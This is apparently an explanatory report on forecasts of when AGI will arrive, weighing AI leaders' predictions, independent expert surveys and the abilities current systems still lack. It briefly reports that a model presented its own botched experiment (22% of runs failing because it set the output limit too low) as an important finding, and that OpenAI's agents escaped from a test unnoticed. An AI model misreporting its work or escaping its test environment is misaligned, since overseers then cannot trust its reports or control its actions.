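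His estimate then shortened quickly, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report. In April he said AGI was very likely within five years. In June, at Stanford's business school, he said three to five years, give or take a year at most. In October he told the Wall Street Journal two to three years. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said.

Hassabis's January range ran from early 2031 to early 2036, and his October range runs from late 2028 to late 2029. If he had learned nothing new in those nine months, "five to ten years" would have become roughly four to nine. Instead, he moved the latest date in his range more than six years earlier.

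Hassabis's earlier forecast is a little unclear. Kanchwala notes in *'It's Soon'* that news outlets cite different figures for it. The two January figures are also hard to reconcile. If "within the decade" meant by the end of 2030, Hassabis was giving AGI an even chance of arriving before his five-to-ten-year range began. But he clearly expects AGI sooner than he did before.

His reasons are less clear. 澎湃新闻 links the change partly to Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company that DeepMind spun off in 2021. In February 2026, Isomorphic reported that its software was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how a protein and a drug-like molecule fit together in the hardest cases. That skill is impressive but narrow, and it has little to do with the gaps Hassabis listed in January. Progress on those gaps would be a better reason to bring the date forward.

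### The Einstein Test

Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, "and I mean all", including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. In January he said AI had begun to prove conjectures, but coming up with an important new conjecture was much harder.

His Einstein Test is meant to check for this kind of originality. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026) describes a version in which developers train a system only on what people knew before 1901, then see whether it can produce the work Albert Einstein published in 1905. That year Einstein argued that light comes in packets, explained that moving molecules make tiny particles in water jitter, and set out special relativity, from which he derived E = mc². Kanchwala describes another version, in which the system is given all knowledge up to 1911 and has to arrive at general relativity, the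 theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915.

These versions differ in how much of Einstein's work the system would start with. By 1911, Einstein had published special relativity and had realised that a person in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration, so a system with that knowledge would already be well on the way to general relativity. A system limited to knowledge from before 1901 would have none of Einstein's 1905 work, but it would have Max Planck's paper of December 1900, which Einstein drew on for his theory of light.

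The test has an advantage over an ordinary exam, because a system can't find the answer in its training data if the data stops before anyone knew it. But running it fairly would be difficult. A single modern footnote in a scanned book could reveal the answer. The question could also reveal too much. Asking whether two observers always agree about the time gives away much of special relativity, and Einstein had to choose his questions himself. A failure would also be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1901 than today's models learn from, so the system might fail because it had read too little rather than because it lacked originality.

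The test also measures how strong a system is in one ability, not how many abilities it has. Almost no physicist could pass it, and a machine that passed might still fail to remember a client's instructions for a few days. Hassabis treats the test as one sign of AGI among others and stresses that the word "general" matters. By his definition, a machine could do most office jobs well and still not be AGI.

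### Minimal AGI and powerful AI

Legg, who works at the same company, uses a less demanding definition of AGI. On Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025, he described "minimal AGI" as an agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can, and gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. He expects "full AGI", which would also match exceptional feats such as Einstein's, to take longer. Hassabis and Legg both name dates around 2028, but Hassabis now expects something like Legg's full AGI around then, while Legg gives even odds only on the minimal kind.

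Legg's forecast is unusual because he has barely changed it since 2009. He argued then that computing power and data would keep growing exponentially, and that researchers would find ways to use them. Most people in the field thought his date was far too early. It hasn't arrived yet, but he set it more than a decade before the chatbots of the 2020s, so he can't have chosen it to help sell them.

Amodei avoids the term AGI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), he defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can do anything a person can do at a computer, work by itself on tasks that take days or weeks, and run as millions of copies. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The system needs no body, though it can control robots and laboratory equipment.

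He wrote in that essay that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or take much longer. In January 2025, according to Kanchwala, he predicted that AI would outdo nearly everyone at nearly everything in two or three years. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he said powerful AI might be only one or two years away. That June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he called it likely if the scaling laws hold for "only a year or two longer". The later end of these ranges has stayed at about 2028, while the early end has slipped from 2026 to 2027.

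Scaling laws are regular relationships between the resources used to train a model and how well it performs. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which Amodei co-wrote, found that a model's error in predicting text falls by about a tenth each time the computing power used efficiently in training grows tenfold. Amodei's essay goes further, describing the laws as predicting an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities. Nobody knows what level of error corresponds to an ability such as running a laboratory, so we can't use a steady fall in error to predict when a model would gain that ability. The broader trend in benchmark scores gives Amodei's claim some support, but nobody knows what scores would correspond to a "country of geniuses" either.

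In October 2025, OpenAI set itself more specific goals: an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. It repeated the second date in *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026. An automated AI researcher would not have to be AGI, since it could be excellent at designing experiments but poor at teaching a class. It matters for forecasts because it could speed up work on everything else.

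Musk's milestone is broader and vaguer. At Davos in January 2026, he said AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and would be by 2027 at the latest. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a July 2025 letter, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" because Meta had seen glimpses of its systems improving themselves. His claim is the hardest to check, because superintelligence could stay "in sight" for decades.

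### Altman's date has no finish line

Altman has given the earliest date for AGI and the least precise definition of it. According to 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), a Chinese technology report, he named the end of 2026 in an interview released on 26 August. Time published *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* (Heath, 2026) the same day. ИноСМИ's *Open AI приблизила революцию в ИИ* (2026), a Russian translation of Time's reporting, says OpenAI believed it was already 80% of the way to AGI.

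We can't tell from a figure like 80% how long the rest will take, because OpenAI hasn't listed the tasks that make up the other 20%. Those tasks may be the hardest.

In November, an interviewer asked Altman whether OpenAI had achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better versions of itself. He answered that, as with AGI, there was no clear line to cross. A clip of this spread online as an announcement that OpenAI had reached AGI. The Chinese finance site JRJ says the clip took his words out of context. Altman went on to say that AI was speeding up OpenAI's research but was "absolutely not" designing its successors without human supervision. His answer is reasonable, since AGI may well arrive gradually, but without a clear line nobody can check on 31 December whether OpenAI has reached AGI.

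Sam Altman had earlier told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", but said a few days later that he had meant this as a spiritual statement, not a literal one. techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* quotes both remarks and his view that AGI still needed many medium-sized breakthroughs but probably no big one.

Altman's statements about the singularity, the point at which AI-driven change becomes too fast for people to follow, are inconsistent. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". In July 2026 he said the moment had arrived, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). By December he was saying we were "on the eve of the singularity", according to *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026). Because these remarks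 conflict, they are better read as descriptions of how fast things feel inside OpenAI than as forecasts. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) adds that he gave no date and said he couldn't make a confident prediction even about 2029.

He is more precise when he talks about particular abilities. In late 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there were no extraordinarily capable models that do things people can't. The models behind the mathematical results of 2026 arguably fit that description already.

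### Forecasts that have come due

Several of the AI company leaders' shorter-term predictions have now reached their target dates, so their accuracy can help readers decide how much weight to give the leaders' next forecasts.

| Forecast | Due | What had happened by then | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk: AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Leading models still lacked basic human abilities, such as lasting memory | Musk moved the date to 2026 or 2027 |
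| Altman: AI agents may join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Programmers used agents widely, but a large effect on most companies was doubtful | Agents took on much more work in 2026 |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Far short across the industry | By June 2026 AI wrote most of the code at major AI companies |
| OpenAI: an automated AI research intern | September 2026 | Altman announced that OpenAI had one | The next target is March 2028 |
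| Altman: systems that find new insights are likely | End of 2026 | AI produced important new mathematics | Not yet applicable |

Musk's forecast is the most clearly wrong. He wrote on X in March 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing long-term memories, which almost every adult does without trying. A year later, Astra was still much worse at office workflows than at research-level mathematics. The forecast was therefore still wrong on any broad reading of "smarter", though someone who cared only about mathematics might disagree. Musk had also been too early in July 2020, when he told the New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years.

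Altman's forecast about agents is harder to judge. Time quotes his January 2025 prediction that agents "may" start to "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". Because he said "may", the prediction can't strictly be false. The first half came true in programming, where agents that write and test code were in wide use by the end of the year. Altman wrote in June 2025 that agents doing real cognitive work had arrived. The second half is doubtful for 2025. In December 2026, he described start-ups in which two or three founders direct a huge fleet of agents. He said this hadn't been possible on such a scale even a year before, so by his own account at least this kind of change came after 2025.

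Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that he expected AI to be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. He added that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and how to design it, so he wasn't predicting that 90% of their work would disappear. That spring, Google said AI was writing well over 30% of its new code, and nothing suggests that the whole industry reached 90% by September. In October 2025, Amodei said the forecast was true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. By June 2026, he was writing that AI produced most of the code at major AI companies.

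"Most" can mean 51%, and AI is most likely to write code at AI companies. So Amodei was wrong about the industry but roughly right about his own company, though the change there came perhaps a month later than he predicted. People who run AI companies see the new tools first, among staff who know how to use them, and may assume everyone else will catch up in a few months.

The forecast about new insights was much more accurate. In a June 2025 essay, Altman wrote that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many researchers had relied on for years. That was a new insight by any reasonable standard. In the same essay, Altman wrote that robots able to do tasks in the real world may arrive in 2027.

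OpenAI also says it met its target for an AI research intern. Constantin (2026), in *‘We now have an AI research intern’*, reports that Altman announced this on 29 September, within the month the company had set. According to 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a summary of Heath's profile, OpenAI had shown Heath an automated research system that could do a week of a junior AI researcher's work. The demonstration supports the claim, but this success counts for less than one judged by outsiders because OpenAI chose the goal, built the system and decided when it had succeeded.

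Sam Altman's alleged prediction that AGI would arrive in 2025 shouldn't count as a miss. Tom's Guide's *Sam Altman claims AGI is coming in 2025* took its headline from an interview for Y Combinator, a start-up investor. Asked what he was excited about in 2025, Altman answered "AGI", then said he was more excited about having a child. That was a careless thing for the head of OpenAI to say, but he was describing what he looked forward to, not giving a considered estimate.

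AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the forecasts by Musk, Altman and Amodei for 2025 as missed. They are three of the five forecasts, out of twelve, that it had settled as of August 2026. The other two were not by company leaders. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the only correct one, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton missed with his 2016 claim that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Three forecasts are a small sample of company leaders' predictions, and the site says it picks the loudest ones, which are probably bolder than the typical one.

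The leaders' missed forecasts were all too early, but a forecast can be too early and still be roughly right about what will happen. If Amodei's forecast of three to six months took fifteen months to come true at the major AI companies, it took two and a half to five times as long as he expected. Multiplying his latest estimate of one to two years by two and a half would put powerful AI two and a half to five years away, between the end of 2028 and the middle of 2031. One example can't establish the right multiplier, and Musk's would be much larger. Still, the fact that these men missed some deadlines by a year isn't enough to show that AGI is thirty years away.

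### What their motives can tell us

Company leaders have strong reasons to say that AGI is near, because the claim attracts investors, recruits and customers. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", and Futurism noted that this suited a company that needed ever more money and computing power. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, and 爱范儿 gives annualised revenues of over $65 billion for Anthropic and about $40 billion for OpenAI. 新智元 argues that Altman had to talk up AGI before OpenAI listed, or investors would compare it with a rival that was more valuable and already profitable.

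Suppose you think there is a 30% chance of AGI within five years, and a chief executive then predicts it will arrive in that time. If you believe he would say so 95% of the time when it was true, and 80% of the time when it was false because he needs investors either way, your estimate should rise only to about 34%. If you believe an expert with nothing to gain would say so 95% of the time when it was true but only 20% of the time when it was false, her forecast should raise your estimate from 30% to about 67%.

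So a motive can make a forecast nearly worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the forecast false or give you a reason to drop below the 30% you started with. A drug company's profits are a reason to examine its trial carefully, though only the trial can show that the drug doesn't work. Likewise, Amodei's argument from scaling laws is as strong or weak as it would be if a retired professor had made it.

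Sceptics can have financial motives too. LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to large language models. He gains if investors agree with his claim at Davos that everyone else is "digging the same trench". But he already held this view at Meta, where he says it made him unpopular, so his financial interest doesn't explain why he believes it.

A change of forecast can be more informative than the forecast itself. Hassabis said "nowhere near" in January 2026, but by October he had cut his estimate by years. He ran the same company in both months and had much the same reasons to talk up AI, so those reasons don't easily explain the change. Competition with OpenAI and Anthropic may have put more pressure on him, but he may also have seen something that changed his mind.

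Company leaders can see unreleased models that outsiders can't. The day before OpenAI released Astra, Altman told Axios (2026) that it had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon" and asked people to take the company's word for it. OpenAI did have a stronger internal model, which produced its proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem. Such access gives insiders an advantage in forecasting the next few months. The advantage shrinks for longer forecasts, such as those for 2029, because they depend on models that no one at OpenAI has seen yet.

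Seeing a model early also doesn't guarantee judging it correctly. 爱范儿 reports that OpenAI had tools that could have warned it when its agents escaped from a test in 2026, but hadn't switched them on because it underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI made this mistake even though it had a commercial reason to exaggerate the model's ability.

Spending shows whether leaders believe what they say. In September 2025, Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow to build superintelligence would be worse. Few people would risk so much on a forecast they had invented for publicity, so this is evidence that he is sincere, though sincere investors can still be wrong and have lost fortunes before. The best evidence of accuracy comes from scoring many forecasts at once. Benjamin Todd did this in *AI wasn't overhyped* (October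 2026) and found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous eighteen months.

Altman's recent calls for restraint are harder to explain as salesmanship, because limits on progress would hold OpenAI back too. Stanciuc reports that Altman wants AI companies to agree on limits to how fast AI can improve itself, and that he called this a regretful conclusion for someone who naturally favours going faster. But a warning that a product may soon be too powerful also advertises it, and shared limits could keep a company's rivals from overtaking it.

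Such limits would also make the forecasts harder to score. Altman told Axios that progress on safety would probably determine how fast OpenAI moves from now on. According to JRJ, he says the company could already have gone further with self-improving AI but chose to slow down. If March 2028 passes without an automated researcher, outsiders will need to know whether OpenAI couldn't build one or decided not to.

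## What can today's systems still not do?

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About three-quarters thought that scaling up current methods, by training bigger models on more data with more computing power, was unlikely to produce AGI. After OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow* described a growing number of researchers who regard language models as a dead end.

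The survey respondents answered before the results of 2026. Even if they are right about scaling, AGI could still arrive soon, because developers have changed their methods as well as the size of their models. Examining the particular abilities that sceptics say are missing is more useful, because we can check whether machines have acquired them.

### Learning on the job

A language model stops learning when its developers finish training it. Its weights, the numerical settings that hold what it has learned, stay fixed while people use it. What a user tells it goes into its context, the text it uses to produce a reply. That context is lost when the conversation ends, so the model can't build up experience of a job from one conversation to the next. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, and Hassabis included it in his list of gaps in January 2026.

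Developers can't easily solve this problem by updating the weights after every conversation, because each weight contributes to many skills. Training a model only on new material tends to damage what it already knew, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, a month of training on a law firm's contracts might make a model worse at chemistry. Developers can limit the damage by mixing in a large sample of the old material, but that makes every update slow and expensive. One model also serves millions of customers, so something it learned from one client could appear in an answer to another.

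Developers have mostly supplied substitutes, one of which is a longer context. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three-quarters of an English word. A model with room for a million tokens can therefore hold about 750,000 words. An employee who reads, hears and writes 20,000 words a day would fill that space in about 37 working days, after which some of the text would have to be removed to make room for more.

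The other substitute is a file of notes that the model writes and later searches. Notes work well for facts, such as a client's dislike of phone calls, but less well for skills. A surgeon who forgot every operation overnight could look up her patients' allergies in a diary, but reading it wouldn't restore the skill she had gained from practice.

Astra won almost everything in the ARC-AGI-3 games when the software preserved its reasoning, but did much worse when it had to rely on its own notes. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage in a test with search tools switched off, so an agent that keeps notes would do better in practice than that score suggests. But the games are short, so they don't show whether preserved reasoning or notes would be enough for a job that lasts years.

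The lack of continual learning may also explain some poor results that look like a lack of ability. In its workplace trial, Epoch AI gave each model a workspace, a Google account and about as much information as a new employee gets, then allowed one attempt at each task. The models had to meet the standard of employees who had been learning it on the job.

This objection still stands. Somebody could refute it by leaving an agent in one job for six months, with no engineer retraining it, and showing that its mistakes decline as fast as a new employee's. The result would count whether the agent improved by changing its weights or by keeping good notes.

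### A child's words and a model's tokens

Bach complains that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need the whole internet. His complaint is about sample efficiency, or how little experience a learner needs. The system he describes to Musser would be "much more compact than us" and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason much better. People don't meet that standard either, but they come much closer than language models do.

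At 20,000 words a day, a generous estimate, a child will have heard or read about 146 million words by her twentieth birthday. Meta said it trained Llama 3, a language model it released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. That is roughly 77,000 times as many.

The ratio overstates the difference in learning efficiency, because the model learned more than any twenty-year-old knows, including tax law, organic chemistry and forty languages. If it learned a thousand times as much as a twenty-year-old, it used only about 77 times as many words for each thing it learned.

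Children also learn by looking. LeCun often points out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second. That comes to about 115 trillion bytes. By this count the child has had nearly twice as much data as a model trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, or about 60 trillion bytes. But children who are blind from birth also learn to talk and reason, so sight can't be the whole explanation. Evolution probably explains much of the rest, because it has given children brains that are already good at learning from people and objects.

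The inefficiency matters more in some fields than in others. Where text is plentiful, it mainly costs money. In mathematics, a program can also generate endless exercises and check the answers, so a system that learns slowly can train on more of them. The inefficiency is a much bigger obstacle in psychotherapy or merger negotiations, where most records are confidential and much of the skill is hard to put into words.

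The 2026 results have weakened one part of the objection. Once trained, Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than a typical successful human player, so language models no longer need far more experience than people for every new task. The objection still holds for training, but it counts against AGI only for someone who shares Chollet's view that intelligence partly means acquiring skills efficiently. A model that had read only 150 million words and reasoned as well as an educated twenty-year-old would answer Bach completely. For forecasting, it would be enough for a model to master a profession that leaves few records.

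### Predicting words and predicting the world

LeCun thinks language models have succeeded because "language is easy". In Kahn's report from Davos, LeCun argues that planning requires a world model, something that connects causes with their effects, and that today's systems can't build one. To plan, we imagine an action, predict its result, do the same for the alternatives and choose the best, as a waiter with a full tray does when he decides which way to go round a chair. LeCun says today's systems can pass the bar exam and write code, but we still have no domestic robots, and no "level-five" cars that can drive themselves anywhere a person could. He thinks training on text alone will never lead to human-level intelligence.

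His company, AMI Labs, wants to build systems that learn world models from video. Some video systems try to predict every pixel of the next frame. On a street lined with trees, such a system has to predict where each leaf will be, which is impossible and useless to a driver. LeCun's design turns each scene into a shorter description, ideally of things like cars and pedestrians, and predicts only the next description. A robot could then try out several actions inside the model and pick the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal.

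If, during training, such a system learns to give every scene the same description, its predictions will all be correct but useless. Engineers therefore have to add a requirement that keeps different scenes distinguishable.

LeCun's remark about text alone fits the language models of 2022 better than those of 2026, which also take in images and operate computers by looking at the screen. Their planning has also improved quickly. Epoch AI tested several models on Slay the Spire, a card-based strategy game in which an early choice can lose the game much later. Within six months, the best models went from almost never winning to winning more than 90% of games at the basic setting, and GPT-6 Astra won 98%.

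At the hardest setting, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of its games and Astra 17%, while Epoch AI estimates that top human players win about 85%. The game is almost ten years old, so the models' training data included plenty of advice about it. There was less about its 2026 sequel, where Astra won 35% of its games on the hardest setting, compared with about 95% for top players, though that setting is easier than the original's. A system that couldn't foresee the consequences of its actions would be unlikely to get this far. But the rules of a card game are easy to put into words, unlike the behaviour of a full tray, so LeCun can accept these results and still say that they don't address his point.

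### Work in the physical world

Robots have no training data on physical skills comparable to the text on the internet. The web contains trillions of words, but very little about how hard fingers should grip a wet glass. A robot also has to act in real time, and it can't undo mistakes such as dropping a plate.

Google DeepMind and other companies build models for controlling robots, but a success rate that sounds impressive may not be good enough for a workplace. A production-line robot that packs 96% of parts correctly, at one part a minute, would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. Whether that is acceptable depends on how easily someone can fix each failure. Most workplaces are also less orderly than a production line, so robots would probably fail more often there.

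A general-purpose language model might also control a robot without special training. If one succeeded in 60 of 100 attempts at household tasks with a simulated humanoid, that would be evidence against the claim that language models are useless in the physical world. However, a simulation can leave out much of what makes real floors and objects difficult to deal with. The result would be much weaker evidence against LeCun's claim that language models will never reach a human level there, because most adults would expect to succeed at such tasks nearly every time.

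Factories have long used robots for repetitive work in prepared surroundings, so the objection applies to unfamiliar ones, where it still holds. Passing Wozniak's coffee test in several hundred different kitchens, with no engineer in the room, would still be a good way to refute it. LeCun's approach would gain a lot of support if a model trained on video beat the language models at such a test after training on less data.

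How much this matters for AGI depends on the definition. If AGI means AI that can take over most jobs, a robot that drops things is a serious problem, because many jobs involve moving objects. Dropping things barely matters under Amodei's definition of powerful AI or the Hendrycks test, neither of which requires a body.

### New ideas

Many sceptics say that language models only recombine what people have already written. They argue that a model trained to predict human text will produce likely continuations, and that a really new idea is an unlikely one. Goertzel made a similar complaint in September 2026, when he said that Astra lacks a creative spark.

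AI had already produced some new mathematics by then. In 1946, Paul Erdős posed the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than a suitably spaced square grid. According to OpenAI's *Milestone* page, one of its models disproved this in May. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis followed in October.

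In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The hypothesis concerns how prime numbers thin out among larger numbers, and had gone unproven since 1859. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes him as saying he found the proof "working with Claude". He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The next day, independent mathematicians reported that several checking programs had found every step valid. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes their statement that they had "full confidence" in the proof.

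Claude can't have copied the proof from its training data, because nobody had one. Any proof in Lean is a long arrangement of permitted steps, so we could call this one a recombination. The same is true of proofs by human mathematicians, so recombination in this sense doesn't limit what Claude or a person can prove.

It is harder to say how original Claude's part was, because Alpöge worked with it and the proof doesn't show which of them had the decisive ideas. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) points out that there is also no full explanation yet that a person could follow. Reading the proof at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. Until mathematicians understand it, they won't know whether it contains a new concept they can use elsewhere or works mainly through its size.

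Riemann also supplied the question, whereas Hassabis's Einstein Test requires a new theory. Proofs suit machines because a computer can check them, so a model can try a thousand approaches and discard the 999 that fail. No program can reliably identify the good ones among a thousand business plans or short stories.

The evidence from outside mathematics is mixed. In autumn 2026, OpenAI interviewed its own researchers about where the ideas for its models had come from. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the researchers said people had come up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas. But the models that Hong tested on research tasks at Epoch AI reused existing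 ideas and tended to stick with their first attempt.

AI systems can now produce new things, but the claim that they rarely find the questions worth asking still holds. It would be disproved if researchers in some field began to organise their work around a concept or conjecture that a model had proposed unprompted.

### Work that nobody has to redo

Even a small error rate makes an agent likely to fail at long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the job, it will finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time. To finish 95% of the time, its error rate per step would have to be 20 times lower. This calculation underestimates any agent that notices and corrects its errors, as people do, so success on long tasks depends heavily on whether models can judge their own work.

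Epoch AI's workplace trial suggests that today's systems often can't do office work to an acceptable standard. It included 11 tasks, from designing graphics to planning research, and scored each result by the share of an employee's checklist that it met. In the October 2026 round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, still count this as a fail because a manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back. The models may also have met the easier checklist items and missed the harder ones.

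In a pilot experiment on other AI models, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style to copy, but it made a graphic too crowded to read easily, while Epoch's designer had drawn a simple chart.

Hong's November round added the newest models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, but two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which helps explain why asking a model to check its own work doesn't solve the problem.

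This is a small trial at one organisation, which set both the tasks and the standard. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. Hong and colleagues expect other jobs to be automated in the same way, with each task handed to the machine once its work no longer needs correcting.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates something similar on a larger scale, namely how often the company's agents finish the tasks its researchers give them without anyone stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. It ranged by type of work from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that delivers models to users. The researchers changed what they chose to delegate over those months, so some of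 the improvement may come from people learning which tasks to hand over.

Low scores are also rising fast on two tests by outsiders. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, and human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the latest results, which come from models older than Fable 5.2. The other test, GDPx, has 206 professional tasks in fields from chip design to law. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*.

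| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, research tasks of two to four hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| OpenAI, research tasks of four to eight hours | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index, best system | 2.5% (at the test's release) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
| GDPx, best model | 12% (1 November 2026) | 19.3% (26 November 2026) |

The four rows aren't comparable. Kan and colleagues made GDPx difficult on purpose, and safety filters stop some models from attempting its cybersecurity and biology tasks. The Center for AI Safety used better supporting software for the newer models, so the rise on the Remote Labor Index isn't entirely due to the models themselves.

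An agent that fails half the time can still be worth having. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes her half an hour. If the attempt fails, she does the task herself. With a 23% success rate she saves 11 minutes on average, and with 46% she saves 53. But if checking takes an hour and a half, she loses time at either rate. Agents have spread fastest in programming partly because programmers can often check code quickly by running it. Writers at Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, tried GPT-6 Astra on every practical task they could think of and concluded that it was a fully capable AI engineer.

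In a survey of 101 OpenAI staff, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months' access to the best agents. Respondents also complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". OpenAI's September report found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents produced.

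So the objection about reliability has weakened, but it still applies to most professional work. It would no longer apply to a given task once employers stopped checking the results. A trial like Epoch's would show this if models met the employee standard in several organisations at their first attempt.

AI could speed this up by helping to improve AI. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic's Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counted as leading when it completed most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision. Some of the ratings came from Claude itself. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at clearly defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the change. METR had no controlled experiment to confirm this, and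 Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. Faster progress on clearly defined tasks may not carry over to the open-ended work at which Epoch found the models weakest.

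## What do independent forecasts show, and how much depends on the definition?

Forecasters outside the AI companies disagree even more than the companies' leaders do. In spring 2026, the typical expert on a large panel expected AGI around 2050, if it came this century. In November, a small group of specialists gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Differences in definition explain some of the disagreement among forecasters but can't explain this gap, because the second group's milestone is at least as demanding as the first's.

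### A panel that says 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute studies how to make and score predictions. It regularly surveys a panel of 339 experts about AI (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The panel includes computer scientists, AI company staff, economists and policy researchers. The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with an excellent record of predicting events.

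The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the latest forecasts of when AGI will arrive, collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The comparison is with human performance in 2025, and the system can cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

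The median expert gives an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. If it does, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also give it an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

Experts give AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40%. By the same calculation, it is 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, and it reaches 50% around 2057 or 2058. These figures are rough because they combine the medians of separate answers.

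A median also hides a lot of disagreement. Across the panel's first rounds of questions, Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and the other half from differences between experts.

The institute asked panellists to estimate the chance that more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, rather than the chance that it would exist. Someone might be sure that AGI will arrive in 2035 but expect colleagues to argue about it until 2040, as people argued about Astra. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an earlier report after critics found an error involving a question of this kind. A footnote in the 2026 announcement gives a different definition, under which AI must beat the top human performance on "the vast majority" of non-physical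 work tasks. This definition requires higher performance, but across a narrower range of tasks.

The panel answered before the summer and autumn results, and some of its forecasts already look too slow. In 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. A proof in November 2026 settled one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis.

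### Who was too slow, and about what?

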